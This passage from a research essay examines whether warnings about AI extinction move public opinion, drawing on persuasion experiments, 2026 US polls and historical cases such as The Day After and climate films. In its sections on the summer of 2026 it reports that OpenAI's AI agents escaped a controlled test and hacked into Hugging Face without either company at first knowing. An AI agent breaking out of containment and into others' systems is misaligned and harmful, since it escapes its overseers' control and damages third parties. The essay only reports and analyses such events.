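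The third experiment, with 4,800 people, did not reproduce this fall. The impact rating rose by 0.11 points, and the published *p*-value of 0.45 implies a 95% range from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4. Averaging the two experiments gives a fall of roughly 0.15 on a ten-point scale. Even if real, a fall of that size would be too small to support the claim that talk of extinction makes readers stop caring about present harms.

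Participants in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to cause it. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi concluded that public discussion "shouldn't be 'either-or'". Participants rated the impact of existential and immediate harms about the same, although the end of humanity would be far worse than a biased hiring tool. They may have been rating how seriously they took each idea.

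The experiments can't show whether people would give up one concern for the other if they had to choose, because someone rating two dangers separately can give both a high score. But a newspaper with one technology reporter has to choose between covering a resignation at Anthropic and covering a faulty benefits system, and a government with one AI bill has to decide what goes in it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, treats the Zurich result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but says that questions remain about how institutions set agendas, distribute funding and direct regulators' attention. Answering those questions would require counting articles, grants and hours of legislative time before and after a surge of extinction warnings.

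Hoes and Gilardi had people read only five headlines and measured their views straight afterwards. Their result therefore doesn't rule out a slower effect from months of coverage, and it doesn't show that the rise in fear of existential harm lasted.

### How much is left after a month, or ten?

The Observatory didn't follow up with its participants, but cited earlier research suggesting that about half of such effects persist. Recent experiments on other topics mostly suggest a smaller share.

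The longest follow-up comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They had British adults discuss a policy issue by text with an AI system or a human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and compared them with people who chatted about a neutral topic. The human persuaders included world champion debaters and professional fundraisers. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, 2,782 of the participants rated the same policies again.

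| | Straight afterwards | 5 to 10 months later | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI persuaders | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 14% |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 points | 0.4 points | 5% |

Agreement was measured on a 100-point scale. The human persuaders' remaining effect was too small to distinguish from zero. In a separate experiment, AI and fundraisers both persuaded people to give more of a £1 bonus to charity, but neither had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

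*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), also about British political issues, found that between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained after one month. Together with the 14% that Hackenburg and colleagues found for AI after ten months, this suggests that opinion falls back quickly and then levels off. If 40% of the remaining effect had survived each month, only about 0.01% would have been left after ten months. The two studies used different AI systems, so the comparison is rough.

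Effects can also fade within days. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,104 Democrats chatted for five minutes with a chatbot, either about how Republicans think about environmental policy or about cats and dogs. Discussing Republicans' views made participants feel warmer towards Republicans, but most of the effect had gone a week later.

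Persuasive effects do not always fade. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) describes an experiment in which a chatbot steered participants' moral judgements about some scenarios and discussed others neutrally. The changes lasted for two weeks and grew over that time. This may be because people seldom come across anything in daily life that pushes them back towards their first opinion of an unfamiliar moral scenario. Democrats, by contrast, hear about Republicans every day, which could push them back towards their earlier opinion of Republicans.

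None of these experiments was about AI extinction, and there appears to be no published randomised test in which readers of an extinction message were contacted again weeks later. It isn't obvious which case such a message would resemble. Many people have no settled opinion to return to, which might help a new one last. But they also have little reason to think about the subject again, so they could forget the article.

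If the Observatory's first-round rise of 6.8 points was all genuine persuasion and faded as these political opinions did, about 2.5 to 3 points would remain after a month and roughly 0.3 to 1 point after most of a year. An annual poll of 1,000 people could not detect a change as small as the latter.

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that the part of the shift that remained at the ten-month follow-up is probably real, because people who had only told researchers what they wanted to hear would be unlikely to keep doing so for that long. They also note that in mass persuasion, how often people see a message can matter more than how persuasive it is. Their participants had one or a few conversations, while someone who followed the news in the summer of 2026 could have seen warnings about AI every week. No experiment has yet tested whether the small effects of that many warnings add up.

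## Did the incidents and warnings of summer 2026 move public opinion?

In the summer of 2026, Americans heard far more about dangerous AI than participants in any experiment had. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers. In September, a researcher left Anthropic and warned that AI might kill everyone. Pollsters then published several alarming results, but most of their questions were new. Answers to the few questions they had also asked before these events changed little or not at all. Answers to the question closest to existential risk were about the same in October 2026 as in August 2025.

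### From Hugging Face to the White House

In the July incident, OpenAI's agents escaped from a controlled test and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without either company knowing at first, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. OpenAI disclosed the break-in over the summer.

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. In a post on X, quoted in International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he wrote that AI's developers sincerely think "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". The post had more than 115 million views a day later, according to the Indian broadcaster NDTV, and the newspaper Mint later put the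 figure above 125 million.

Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and would have received his first shares after six. He gave up that money to issue his warning, so he was probably sincere, though that doesn't make him right. He told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he was worried about what the company would do as the pressure to win increased.

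Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that current models pose no such threat, but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Coxon told CNN much the same about current models. Coxon's phrase "the end of the decade" means about 2030, while Hubinger's "the next decade" runs to 2036. A reader could easily have combined the two statements into a 10% chance of extinction by 2030, which neither man claimed.

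Politicians and company heads responded within days. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI backed a slower pace of development. Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a bill to ban the development of superintelligence, and The Blaze reported that President Trump rejected the idea because he wanted America to lead the AI race. Trump has also called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Around the end of September, he announced that six companies had agreed to voluntary safety principles. CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* notes that the agreement states no consequences for companies that ignore it.

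All this makes it hard to isolate the effect of the resignation. Someone polled in late September might have been reacting to Coxon, Hubinger, the chief executives or Trump.

### Questions asked before and after

Four poll questions have published results from before and after at least some of these events. The news agency Reuters and the polling firm Ipsos asked three of them.

| Question | Earlier | Later | Events in between |
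|---|---|---|---|
| AI is having a negative impact on society (Reuters/Ipsos, adults) | 36%, August 2026 | 39%, 17–20 September 2026 | Coxon's resignation |
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life (Quinnipiac, adults) | 55%, March 2026 | 53%, September 2026 | Hugging Face, Coxon's resignation |
| AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind (Reuters/Ipsos, voters) | about 62%, August 2025 | 62%, 30 September–5 October 2026 | The book, Hugging Face, Coxon's resignation |
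| The government should not use AI to choose military targets (Reuters/Ipsos, voters) | 49%, August 2025 | 57%, 30 September–5 October 2026 | The book, Hugging Face, Coxon's resignation |

The rise from 36% to 39% fits the resignation best in time, and 39% was the highest figure since Reuters/Ipsos began asking the question in March. But the September poll had only 1,277 respondents. If the August poll was the same size, the standard error of the difference is

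√(0.36 × 0.64/1277 + 0.39 × 0.61/1277) ≈ 0.019,

or 1.9 percentage points. The rise is therefore about 1.6 standard errors. If opinion had not changed at all, two such polls would still differ by 3 points or more about 12% of the time. The 95% range for the true change runs from a fall of about 1 point to a rise of about 7.

Even if the August poll had surveyed 4,500 people, the standard error would have been about 1.5 points, and the rise would still have fallen just short of the usual threshold for significance. Because of rounding, the reported rise from 36% to 39% could be anything from 2 to 4 points. Reuters/Ipsos would have needed about 4,100 people in each poll to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 3-point rise.

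So the September result is compatible with the resignation having had a modest effect or none. It also measures whether people think AI is harming society now. Coxon was warning about systems that don't exist yet, so a person could agree with his whole post and still answer that AI's present impact is mixed.

### The question about humankind's future

The third row of the table is much better evidence about existential risk. In October 2026, 62% of registered voters thought AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind. CNA reports that the share was roughly the same in August 2025, a month before Yudkowsky and Soares published their book. In the 14 months between the two polls, Americans heard about the book, the October 2025 statement against superintelligence, the Hugging Face incident and Coxon's resignation.

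The two Reuters/Ipsos polls were probably large enough to show a true rise of 3 or 4 points. According to Government Technology's *What percentage of Americans think AI is bad for humanity?*, the first surveyed 4,446 adults from 13 to 18 August 2025. The second surveyed 4,506 adults in the autumn of 2026, of whom 3,526 were registered voters. If the first poll had about as many registered voters, the standard error of the difference is 1.2 points.

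In the same two polls, though, the share of voters who thought the government shouldn't use AI to choose targets for military strikes rose by 8 points, nearly seven standard errors. This shows that voters' opinions on AI could change during those 14 months and that the polls could detect it.

However, a question about what AI "could" do does not measure how likely people think it is. Someone who gave extinction a 2% chance in 2025 and a 20% chance after reading about Coxon would probably answer yes both times. The results change only when people switch between yes and no, and switches in opposite directions cancel out. Many people who already accepted the danger may therefore have come to think it more likely, but the figures make it less plausible that the summer convinced large numbers of people who had dismissed it.

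Well before 2026, most Americans thought AI could be dangerous. Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) reports that 67% of adults polled in August 2025 thought AI would have unpredictable consequences that people ultimately couldn't control. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) reported in May that 61% believed AI could threaten civilisation, in a poll the Center for AI Safety cited that month. That figure and the 62% from 2026 don't show a trend, because the question's wording has changed and the 2026 figure covers voters instead of all adults. But the 2023 result is evidence that the events of 2026 didn't create majority belief in the danger.

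The best evidence that the summer's incidents and warnings moved opinion is YouGov's finding that liberals' concern about AI ending humanity rose 19 points between 2023 and September 2026. That rise is too large to dismiss, but it spans three years, so it's unclear how much of it came after July.

### Americans were already turning against AI

A rise in September means less if opinion was already moving that way. In late July, Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* covered the Gallup survey, which found that the share who think AI does more harm than good had risen 8 points in a year, or about two-thirds of a point a month. If the Reuters/Ipsos measure was rising at a similar rate, nearly a point of its 3-point increase would have happened without Coxon.

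Americans also grew angrier about AI. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 19% described themselves as angry in late 2024 and 30% did in August 2026. The August survey followed the Hugging Face incident but came before the resignation. Anger wasn't measured in the roughly 20 months between the two surveys, so it is unclear whether it rose steadily or jumped in July. Half of Americans called themselves worried, as did 48% of people who used AI every day.

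Worry about jobs probably explains more of this trend than worry about extinction. In the Gallup survey, nearly eight in ten adults expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next decade, and only 27% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly. In a poll of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, CBS News found that people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about it in other ways. This is only a correlation, and a generally pessimistic person may well expect both unemployment and catastrophe. But worry about jobs would help explain why dislike of AI grew by 8 points in a year while the share who think AI could endanger humankind hardly changed.

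### Did people notice?

In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of adults said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown and more oversight. That is high for a story about AI policy, but people tend to overstate how closely they follow the news, and some may have said yes after seeing one headline. The question was about the companies, so the poll doesn't measure how many people had heard of Coxon.

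If the whole 3-point rise in negative views was real and happened only among the 69% who had followed the story, the share with a negative view in that group would have risen by 3/0.69, or about 4.3 points. That is a plausible effect for a major news story, but more than nine in ten of the people who followed it would have given the same answer without it, assuming few of them changed in the other direction.

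Many people may not have had a settled opinion to change. Only 11% of the September sample called AI's impact positive, while about half were unsure or didn't answer. In October, ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos asked whether AI was good or bad for society, and nearly everyone chose a side: 57% called it bad and 42% good. Both shares were far higher than in September, and the positive share had grown more. This is probably because many people who were unsure in September leaned towards "good" when asked to choose, not because opinion changed in a few weeks. A news story can move people like these from "not sure" to "negative" without changing a firm belief.

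### New beliefs, new attention or new polls?

The events could have produced September's alarming headlines in three ways. They could have changed what people believe about AI, reminded people of fears they already had, or led pollsters to ask about those fears more often. In the third case, the number of alarming results would rise even if public opinion hadn't changed.

Several pollsters asked the public about AI in the weeks after the resignation. Two days after it, on 10 September, YouGov asked people in Britain a new daily question, *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence ending all human life* (2026), about whether such an outcome was realistic. In the United States, Politico began fieldwork on 13 September, CBS News on the 16th, Reuters/Ipsos on the 17th and YouGov, for *The Economist*, on the 18th. CNN published its results on the 24th. The Yeshiva World's *AI ANXIETY*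 (2026) reports that three-quarters of Americans in the CNN poll felt more fearful and concerned than hopeful and excited about AI's rapid growth, and that nearly nine in ten were more concerned than excited about AI surpassing human intelligence. Quinnipiac's poll followed on the 30th.

Politico's 63% and CNN's three-quarters don't show whether opinion had changed since June, because no June results were published for the same questions, and the answers might have been the same then. When Quinnipiac repeated a question from March, it described the result as "little changed". Still, with seven polls in three weeks, someone who read about all of them could reasonably have felt that the country was becoming frightened.

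The news probably also drew more attention to existing fears, an effect called agenda-setting, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The Existential Risk Observatory found the pattern agenda-setting would produce, with unprompted awareness rising 10 points between December 2025 and August 2026 while the 62% figure stayed flat. But the August survey was too early to reflect Coxon, and only its last few weeks could reflect Hugging Face. If the September news mainly drew attention to existing fears, an autumn survey with the same open question should show another rise.

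New beliefs are the hardest to detect, because polls that interview different people each time can miss individual changes. If 10% of voters became convinced that AI could endanger humankind and another 10% stopped believing it, the total would stay at 62%. Researchers have to interview the same people again to see such changes.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center could measure whether opinion moved by surveying the same people again. *AI W38 Topline* (2026) reports its survey of 1,320 American adults between 16 June and 19 July 2026, 1,241 of whom had also taken part in February and March. The interviews ended seven weeks before Coxon resigned, so they provide a clean baseline for his warning and a nearly clean one for the Hugging Face incident.

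A panel like this is also more precise. Annenberg's weighting makes its sample about as informative as a simple random sample 1.67 times smaller. For a question on which opinion is evenly split, two separate samples of 1,241 people would give a standard error for the change of

√(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 1.67/1241) ≈ 0.026,

or 2.6 points. People tend to repeat their earlier answers, which removes much of the random variation. If the answers at the two dates had a correlation of 0.7, the standard error would fall to 2.6 × √(1 − 0.7) ≈ 1.4 points. Annenberg could then usually detect a change of about 4 points, where separate samples would need one of about 7. It could also check whether people who had heard about Coxon changed more than those who hadn't. The main drawback is that people who answer questions about AI every few months may start paying more attention to it than their neighbours do.

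### Did the concern last into October?

The October polls show that many Americans were still worried about AI a month after the resignation. AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) puts that share at 64%. In the ABC poll, 33% saw a high risk that the growth of AI would lead to human extinction. The nearest comparison is Politico's poll in the week after the resignation, in which 37% called the risk that AI would destroy humanity significant or almost certain. Because the two questions used different wording and scales, the 4-point gap is not reliable evidence of whether concern was fading.

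The stable 62% in the Reuters/Ipsos series doesn't settle this either. Reuters/Ipsos has published no September reading for that question, so a jump to 67% in mid-September that had reversed by October would have gone unseen. We can only conclude that any surge in belief was either small or mostly gone within four weeks.

In the October poll, 57% of voters thought the Trump administration wasn't taking the risks of AI seriously enough or at all, including a third of Republicans, and 54% thought the same of Congress. The poll also found that 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported stricter regulation. But regulation was already popular in August 2025, when 68% of adults wanted the government to regulate AI for public safety. The two questions differ too much to show whether support had grown.

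### Warnings from executives and accounts of real incidents

National polls can't show which of the summer's events people found most convincing. The best available evidence comes from the research firm Engagious, which happened to be testing messages about AI risk while the news about Hugging Face was coming out. It held focus groups on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August, with separate groups for conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In these dial tests, participants turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about each part of a message.

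Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the first script told people to worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about it. This argument was "fairly convincing to liberals" but not to conservatives. For the August groups, Engagious replaced the warnings with a plain account of what OpenAI's agents had done to Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard about it, and many were horrified. Engagious describes the effect as sizable and says participants stopped seeing future dangers as implausible fearmongering.

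There are good reasons to expect this difference. Listeners have to trust a forecaster to believe a forecast, and most Americans have little trust in the people who made these. In Quinnipiac University's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. Listeners may also suspect that an executive who calls his product dangerously powerful is advertising it. Coxon seems to have expected that reaction, since he insisted in his post that the warning was "not a marketing stunt". Incidents require less trust, because listeners only have to believe that they happened.

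The ABC poll fits this account reasonably well. Overall, 73% of respondents saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, more than for any other danger reported, and this included majorities in every party. By comparison, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. Republicans and Democrats agreed far more about hacking, a kind of harm that had already occurred, than about extinction, which experts were predicting.

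But the focus groups are weak evidence that the incident made the difference, because Engagious also changed its script between the rounds. It replaced the claim that AI is making people dumber, which had been poorly received, with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which did much better. It also added an admission that AI risk sounds like Hollywood science fiction. Participants in August brought up *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Star Trek*, and the admission may have disarmed sceptics who would otherwise have raised the films as an objection. Different people took part in August, and focus groups are too small to represent all conservatives or all liberals. Engagious describes the reactions in words and gives no dial scores.

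News coverage in the weeks between the rounds is a less likely explanation, because most participants knew nothing about the Hugging Face incident until a researcher read them a script about it, even though it had alarmed specialists for weeks. If these participants were at all typical, the incident can't have changed national opinion much by August, however persuasive the story is to people who hear it.

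Engagious was also looking for a story that would build support for regulation, and it calls the result a "compelling narrative in support of safety guardrails". The script began with jobs, data centres and harm to children, moved on to the Hugging Face incident and then to future catastrophe, and ended with six policies, such as government testing of AI systems and a "kill switch" for companies to use in a crisis. Participants heard about the incident after several minutes of other complaints about AI, and it might have less effect on someone who heard about it without that lead-in.

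The campaign may not have needed people to fear catastrophe. In July, participants supported the six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. Conservatives disliked "more regulation" in general because they distrusted bureaucracy, but they were more receptive to specific measures. Some conservative men feared that nothing would restrain China if the United States restrained itself, and most of them supported a binding international agreement.

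The Engagious test doesn't show that expert warnings fail with conservatives, because it tested three chief executives, who profit from the technology. Coxon and Hubinger might have been more credible, since Coxon had given up his shares and Hubinger was contradicting the reassuring tone that companies usually prefer. But Hubinger's figure could have reassured people who already thought the risk was higher. In the AI Impacts polls of 2024, the median American gave catastrophe an 11% chance before reading any argument, although that question had no deadline and included losing power as well as extinction. Researchers could test which warnings work by randomly assigning conservatives to an executive's warning, a researcher's resignation or the Hugging Face story. They would need about 400 people per message to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two messages.

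Participants also seem to have drawn a broader conclusion from the Hugging Face story than it supports. It shows that AI agents can get out of a test and break into real systems without their makers noticing. Coxon calls such incidents "warning shots", but he also says that hacking and damage to infrastructure are the worst that current models can do. LeCun blames the same incident on badly designed enclosures. Engagious's participants did hear an opposing script, with promises of miraculous gains in health, food production and the economy, but they didn't believe many of its claims. Nobody told them that better engineering might have prevented the break-in, so it is unclear whether conservatives would have found the story as alarming after hearing LeCun's explanation.

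## How long did opinion shifts last after earlier books, films and accidents?

Films about nuclear war and climate change have shifted the opinions many viewers reported, but few researchers checked whether the shifts lasted. Most who did waited about a month. One study followed up 10 to 14 weeks after people saw a climate film and found that the rise in their concern had disappeared. Experiments on AI messages have rarely measured opinion beyond the first day, so these older cases are among the better guides to the lasting effect a book or a summer of alarming events might have.

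### The Day After and the argument about it

On 20 November 1983, the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on the Midwest. Estimates of its audience range from just over 80 million to 100 million, at least a third of the country. Two research teams surveyed the public around the time of the broadcast, and their findings seem to conflict.

In *Before and After "The Day After"*, Adams and colleagues (1984) interviewed 510 people by telephone on the evening of the broadcast before the film began, and another 418 after it ended. Support for a mutual freeze, in which both superpowers would stop adding nuclear weapons, was the same in both groups, as were views on how likely and how severe a nuclear war would be. The one clear change favoured President Ronald Reagan. The share who declined to say whether he or the Democrat Walter Mondale was more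 likely to preside over a nuclear war rose from 47% before the film to 58% after it. That difference is about 3.4 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but hardly anyone had expected the film to help Reagan.

The survey could easily have missed a modest effect on the freeze. Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reviewed more than 50 studies and put support for a mutual freeze at 77%. At that level, the 95% margin on a change between the two groups is

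1.96 × √(0.77 × 0.23 × (1/510 + 1/418)) ≈ 0.054,

or 5.4 percentage points. A true shift of 3 or 4 points would probably have gone unnoticed.

Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed the same people two weeks before the film was broadcast and again afterwards, and found substantial changes. Nuclear war had become more salient, and people rated their chances of surviving one lower and had less desire to survive it. They were less confident that their own political actions could help prevent a war, yet more of them said they intended to take part in antinuclear activities. Many of these changes also appeared among people who hadn't watched the film, although the increase in intended activism was strongest among viewers.

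The timing of the first interviews may explain much of the disagreement. Commentators had argued about the film for weeks before it aired. If that argument had already affected people, Adams and colleagues would have found the effect in both their first and second groups, and recorded no change. Schofield and Pavelchak started earlier, so they could detect some of the effect. The two teams also emphasised different things, and opinions on weapons policy can stay the same while people feel more helpless.

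Schofield and Pavelchak concluded that the controversy contributed to the film's impact. This is plausible, but a change among non-viewers could also have come from other news, such as the Soviet walkout from arms talks in Geneva three days after the broadcast. Powell (2023), in *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter*, also notes that Americans' expectation of nuclear war had peaked in 1982 and was already falling when the film appeared.

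People's new intentions don't seem to have led to a surge in activity. In *Before and after the day after*, a later article on the broadcast-night surveys, Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986) also examined how many people contacted the White House, Congress, ABC, counselling services and antinuclear groups. They found no new campaign against nuclear weapons. Contact numbers are better evidence of behaviour than survey answers, though they would miss someone who joined a local group months later.

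### Why comparing viewers with non-viewers misleads

In the 2004 disaster film *The Day After Tomorrow*, global warming shuts down an ocean current and brings on an ice age almost at once. For *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow*, Leiserowitz (2004) surveyed Americans nationally a week before the film's release and again about four weeks later, with extra viewers in the second survey to compare them with non-viewers. In a later essay on the film, he reports that 83% of viewers were concerned about global warming, compared with 72% of non-viewers. Viewers were also more worried and more supportive of climate policy, even after he controlled for demographic and political differences.

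Self-selection could produce an 11-point gap without the film changing anybody's mind. About 10% of Americans saw it, and 83% of viewers were concerned, compared with 72% of non-viewers, so overall concern was about 0.1 × 83% + 0.9 × 72% ≈ 73%. If the film changed no opinions, then 8.3/73.1, or 11.4%, of concerned people went to see it, compared with 1.7/26.9, or 6.3%, of unconcerned people. The whole gap would therefore appear if concerned people were 1.8 times as likely to go. Controlling for age or party removes some of this bias, but two Democrats of the same age can differ greatly in how much they care about the climate, and the one who cares more may be more likely to see the film.

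The problem is worse when more people went to the film because they were interested in the climate, and that share differed between audiences. *Double Impact* (Reusswig, Schwarzkopf and Pohlenz, 2004) found that 36% of cinema-goers in Germany gave interest in the climate as a reason for seeing the film. *Does tomorrow ever come?* (Lowe, Brown and colleagues, 2006) found that only 5% did in the English city of Norwich, while 74% had liked the trailer. People's existing views therefore probably had less influence on who saw this blockbuster than they would on who watches a climate documentary or attends a public talk on why superhuman AI would kill everyone.

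Leiserowitz concludes that narrative films can have social impact "at scale". If the 11 points were entirely due to the film, it would have made about three million Americans concerned. But it would have raised national concern by only 0.11 × 10%, or 1.1 points, which is too small a change for an ordinary poll of 1,000 people to detect.

### More worried, but less convinced

The German and British teams questioned the same cinema-goers before and after the film, so they weren't comparing different kinds of people. Neither team had a control group. Both found that viewers rated climate change, or its effects on them, as less likely after the film.

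Reusswig and colleagues matched answers that 1,118 people in six German cities gave before and after viewing. The share who called climate change "very probable" fell from 42% to 26%. Of the 461 people who started at "very probable", 247 gave a lower answer afterwards, mostly "rather probable", while 69 others moved up to "very probable". The researchers had expected the opposite. They suggest that viewers arrived thinking of climate change as slow warming, saw a sudden freeze, and began to doubt whether they had understood climate change at all.

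In Norwich, 301 people completed both questionnaires. Their average concern about climate change rose from 4.20 to 4.39 on a five-point scale; it rose for 26% of people and fell for 12%. But their belief that they would experience climate change in their lifetime fell from 5.55 to 5.32 on an eight-point scale. Concern about radioactive waste and the loss of species also rose, although the film is about neither. Concern about terrorism, AIDS and poverty didn't change significantly, so people weren't just giving higher answers to everything, as demand effects or a gloomy mood might have led them to do. Lowe and colleagues suggest that people think of environmental problems as connected.

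These results are a good reason to measure concern and perceived probability separately when judging messages about AI. A dramatic story can make people worry more about a danger while its least believable scenes make them doubt it will happen. The film would have seemed a success to someone who measured only concern in Norwich, but a failure to someone who measured only probability in Germany.

### What was left weeks later

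About four weeks after the German screenings, Reusswig and colleagues telephoned viewers who had left their numbers and matched 101 of them to both earlier questionnaires. For each question, the table shows how many of the roughly 100 respondents gave a particular answer.

| Answer | Before the film | Straight afterwards | Four weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change is very probable | 48 | 30 | 33 |
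| Effective climate measures are not all that expensive | 41 | 29 | 52 |

Most of the fall in perceived probability remained after a month, so a film's effect can last at least that long, even when it is the opposite of what the director wanted. The answers about cost fell and then rose well above their starting level, and the film can't easily explain both changes. People may have answered differently because they were now talking to an interviewer instead of filling in a form, or they may never have had a settled view of the cost. The group is also small, and people who give their phone number to climate researchers are probably more interested in the subject than most.

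Promises to act are even harder to interpret. After the film, 44% of the Norwich viewers said they would try to do more about climate change, but fewer than 3% said they would join an environmental group or lobby the government. Only 11 people came to the focus groups a month later. Some said they were recycling more, and one said the feelings fade "as you get on with your day-to-day life".

Jessica Nolan (2010), in *"An Inconvenient Truth" Increases Knowledge, Concern, and Willingness to Reduce Greenhouse Gases*, studied cinema-goers and students who watched *An Inconvenient Truth*, Al Gore's 2006 documentary on global warming. After watching it, both groups knew more about global warming, were more concerned about it, and were more willing to cut their emissions. But a month later, the students' willingness had not necessarily led them to act.

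Some researchers waited longer than a month. Leiserowitz mentions a third national survey about *The Day After Tomorrow*, done four months later to look for lasting effects, but doesn't report its results separately. Howell surveyed viewers of *The Age of Stupid*, a later British film about climate catastrophe, in three stages. Straight after the film they were more concerned, more motivated to act and more confident that they could make a difference, but all three effects had disappeared 10 to 14 weeks later. Even so, some viewers had taken steps to reduce their emissions, and others said that practical obstacles had stopped them, such as renting a home they couldn't insulate. A change of habit can evidently outlast the worry that prompted it, at least when people know what to do and can do it themselves. It is harder to think of a similar step that someone worried about AI could take. Howell's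 viewers were already unusually concerned about the climate before the film, so their concern had little room to grow.

### National opinion after An Inconvenient Truth

The Pew Research Center found a larger change in Americans' beliefs after Gore's film than Gallup did. In Pew's polls, the share who attributed global warming to human activity rose from 41% to 50% in the months after the film's release, according to The Conversation's *Ten years on*. Gallup's *Did Hollywood's Glare Heat Up Public Concern About Global Warming?* (2007) reports 58% in March 2006, two months before the release, and 61% a year later, the same as in 2003. Gallup's 3-point rise could be chance. The two pollsters worded their questions differently, and Pew's later poll was closer to the release, so it may have caught a brief rise that had mostly faded by the following March.

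Worry about global warming was already growing before the film opened in cinemas, and it grew at the same pace over the following year. The share of Americans who worried "a great deal" rose from 26% in 2004 to 36% in March 2006, shortly before the film opened, and to 41% in March 2007, an average of 5 points a year in both periods. Hurricane Katrina, in August 2005, probably contributed. Gallup points out that 40% had worried a great deal in 2000, before worry dropped under President George W. Bush, mostly among Republicans.

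The later rise didn't last either. Leiserowitz told BusinessDay that belief in global warming climbed through the early 2000s to a peak in 2008, then fell from 71% to 57% in about 18 months. His team considered the economy, media coverage and cold winters, but concluded that the main cause was Republican leaders, many of whom had begun to call climate change a hoax. National opinion took about a decade to return to its 2008 level. By then, concern had risen sharply among Democrats and independents but stayed roughly flat among Republicans.

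If his explanation is right, party leaders can undo in a year and a half the public concern that films, reports and a Nobel Prize helped build over several years. The president already calls the warnings about AI a hoax, but conservatives' concern about AI ending humanity has hardly changed in YouGov's polls so far, so it is too early to assume that the same thing is happening again.

### Influence on officials

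A book or film can matter a great deal without moving the polls if it reaches the right official. According to GBH's *Forty years after The Day After* (2023), the media scholar David Craig thinks the important effect of *The Day After* was on Reagan. He considers the shift in public opinion nominal, because most people already favoured disarmament. Reagan saw the film before the broadcast and wrote in his diary that it had depressed him. Four years later he signed a treaty with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev that banned a whole class of nuclear missiles. Mental Floss' *When The Day After Terrorized 100 Million Viewers* calls the film's part in this "longstanding speculation", which seems fair. The diary is good evidence that the film upset Reagan, but a treaty also needs a willing partner, and Gorbachev didn't come to power until 1985.

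The government's response to *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's 1962 book on pesticides, is better documented. President Kennedy's science advisers published a report on pesticide use in May 1963, and Carson testified to a Senate subcommittee the next month. The United States banned most uses of DDT in 1972. The evidence for the book's influence comes from official reports and hearings, not from a survey of readers before and after. It shows that officials took up her subject quickly, but not how much of the ban was due to her, because in the intervening years campaigners fought long court cases over DDT and the government set up a new environmental agency.

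MIRI makes the same kind of claim when it reports that members of Congress found *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* influential. Hearings, bills or a government review that cited the book would be stronger evidence than a change in the polls, and easier to date.

### What might make a shift last

These cases support only guesses about what makes an effect last, because researchers can't assign movements or disasters at random.

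Repeated coverage probably helps opinion shifts last. Americans' concern about climate change rose for several years while they heard about a disaster film, a hurricane, a documentary, a major scientific report and a new Californian climate law. Researchers who followed the audience of a single film found smaller changes, some of which faded within weeks. When there is a long run of events, however, nobody can tell which of them affected opinion.

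Personal experience of harm may also make opinion shifts last longer, but the evidence is poor. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979, American support for building more reactors dropped, recovered somewhat, and then declined over the following years. This shift looks more durable than the effect of most films, but the accident may not have been its only cause. *The China Syndrome*, a thriller about a reactor accident, had opened 12 days earlier, and the Chernobyl disaster followed in 1986. Most Americans also experienced Three Mile Island through the news, as they did the Hugging Face incident, so the case is a weak test of personal experience.

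An organised movement with a simple policy seems to be useful mainly for the minority who are ready to act. When *The Day After* appeared, the nuclear freeze campaign had a simple demand and had already held an enormous rally in New York in June 1982, so viewers who wanted to act could join it. Yet the film did not noticeably enlarge the campaign, perhaps because most people who might have joined already had.

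### Was nuclear war easier to imagine than an AI takeover?

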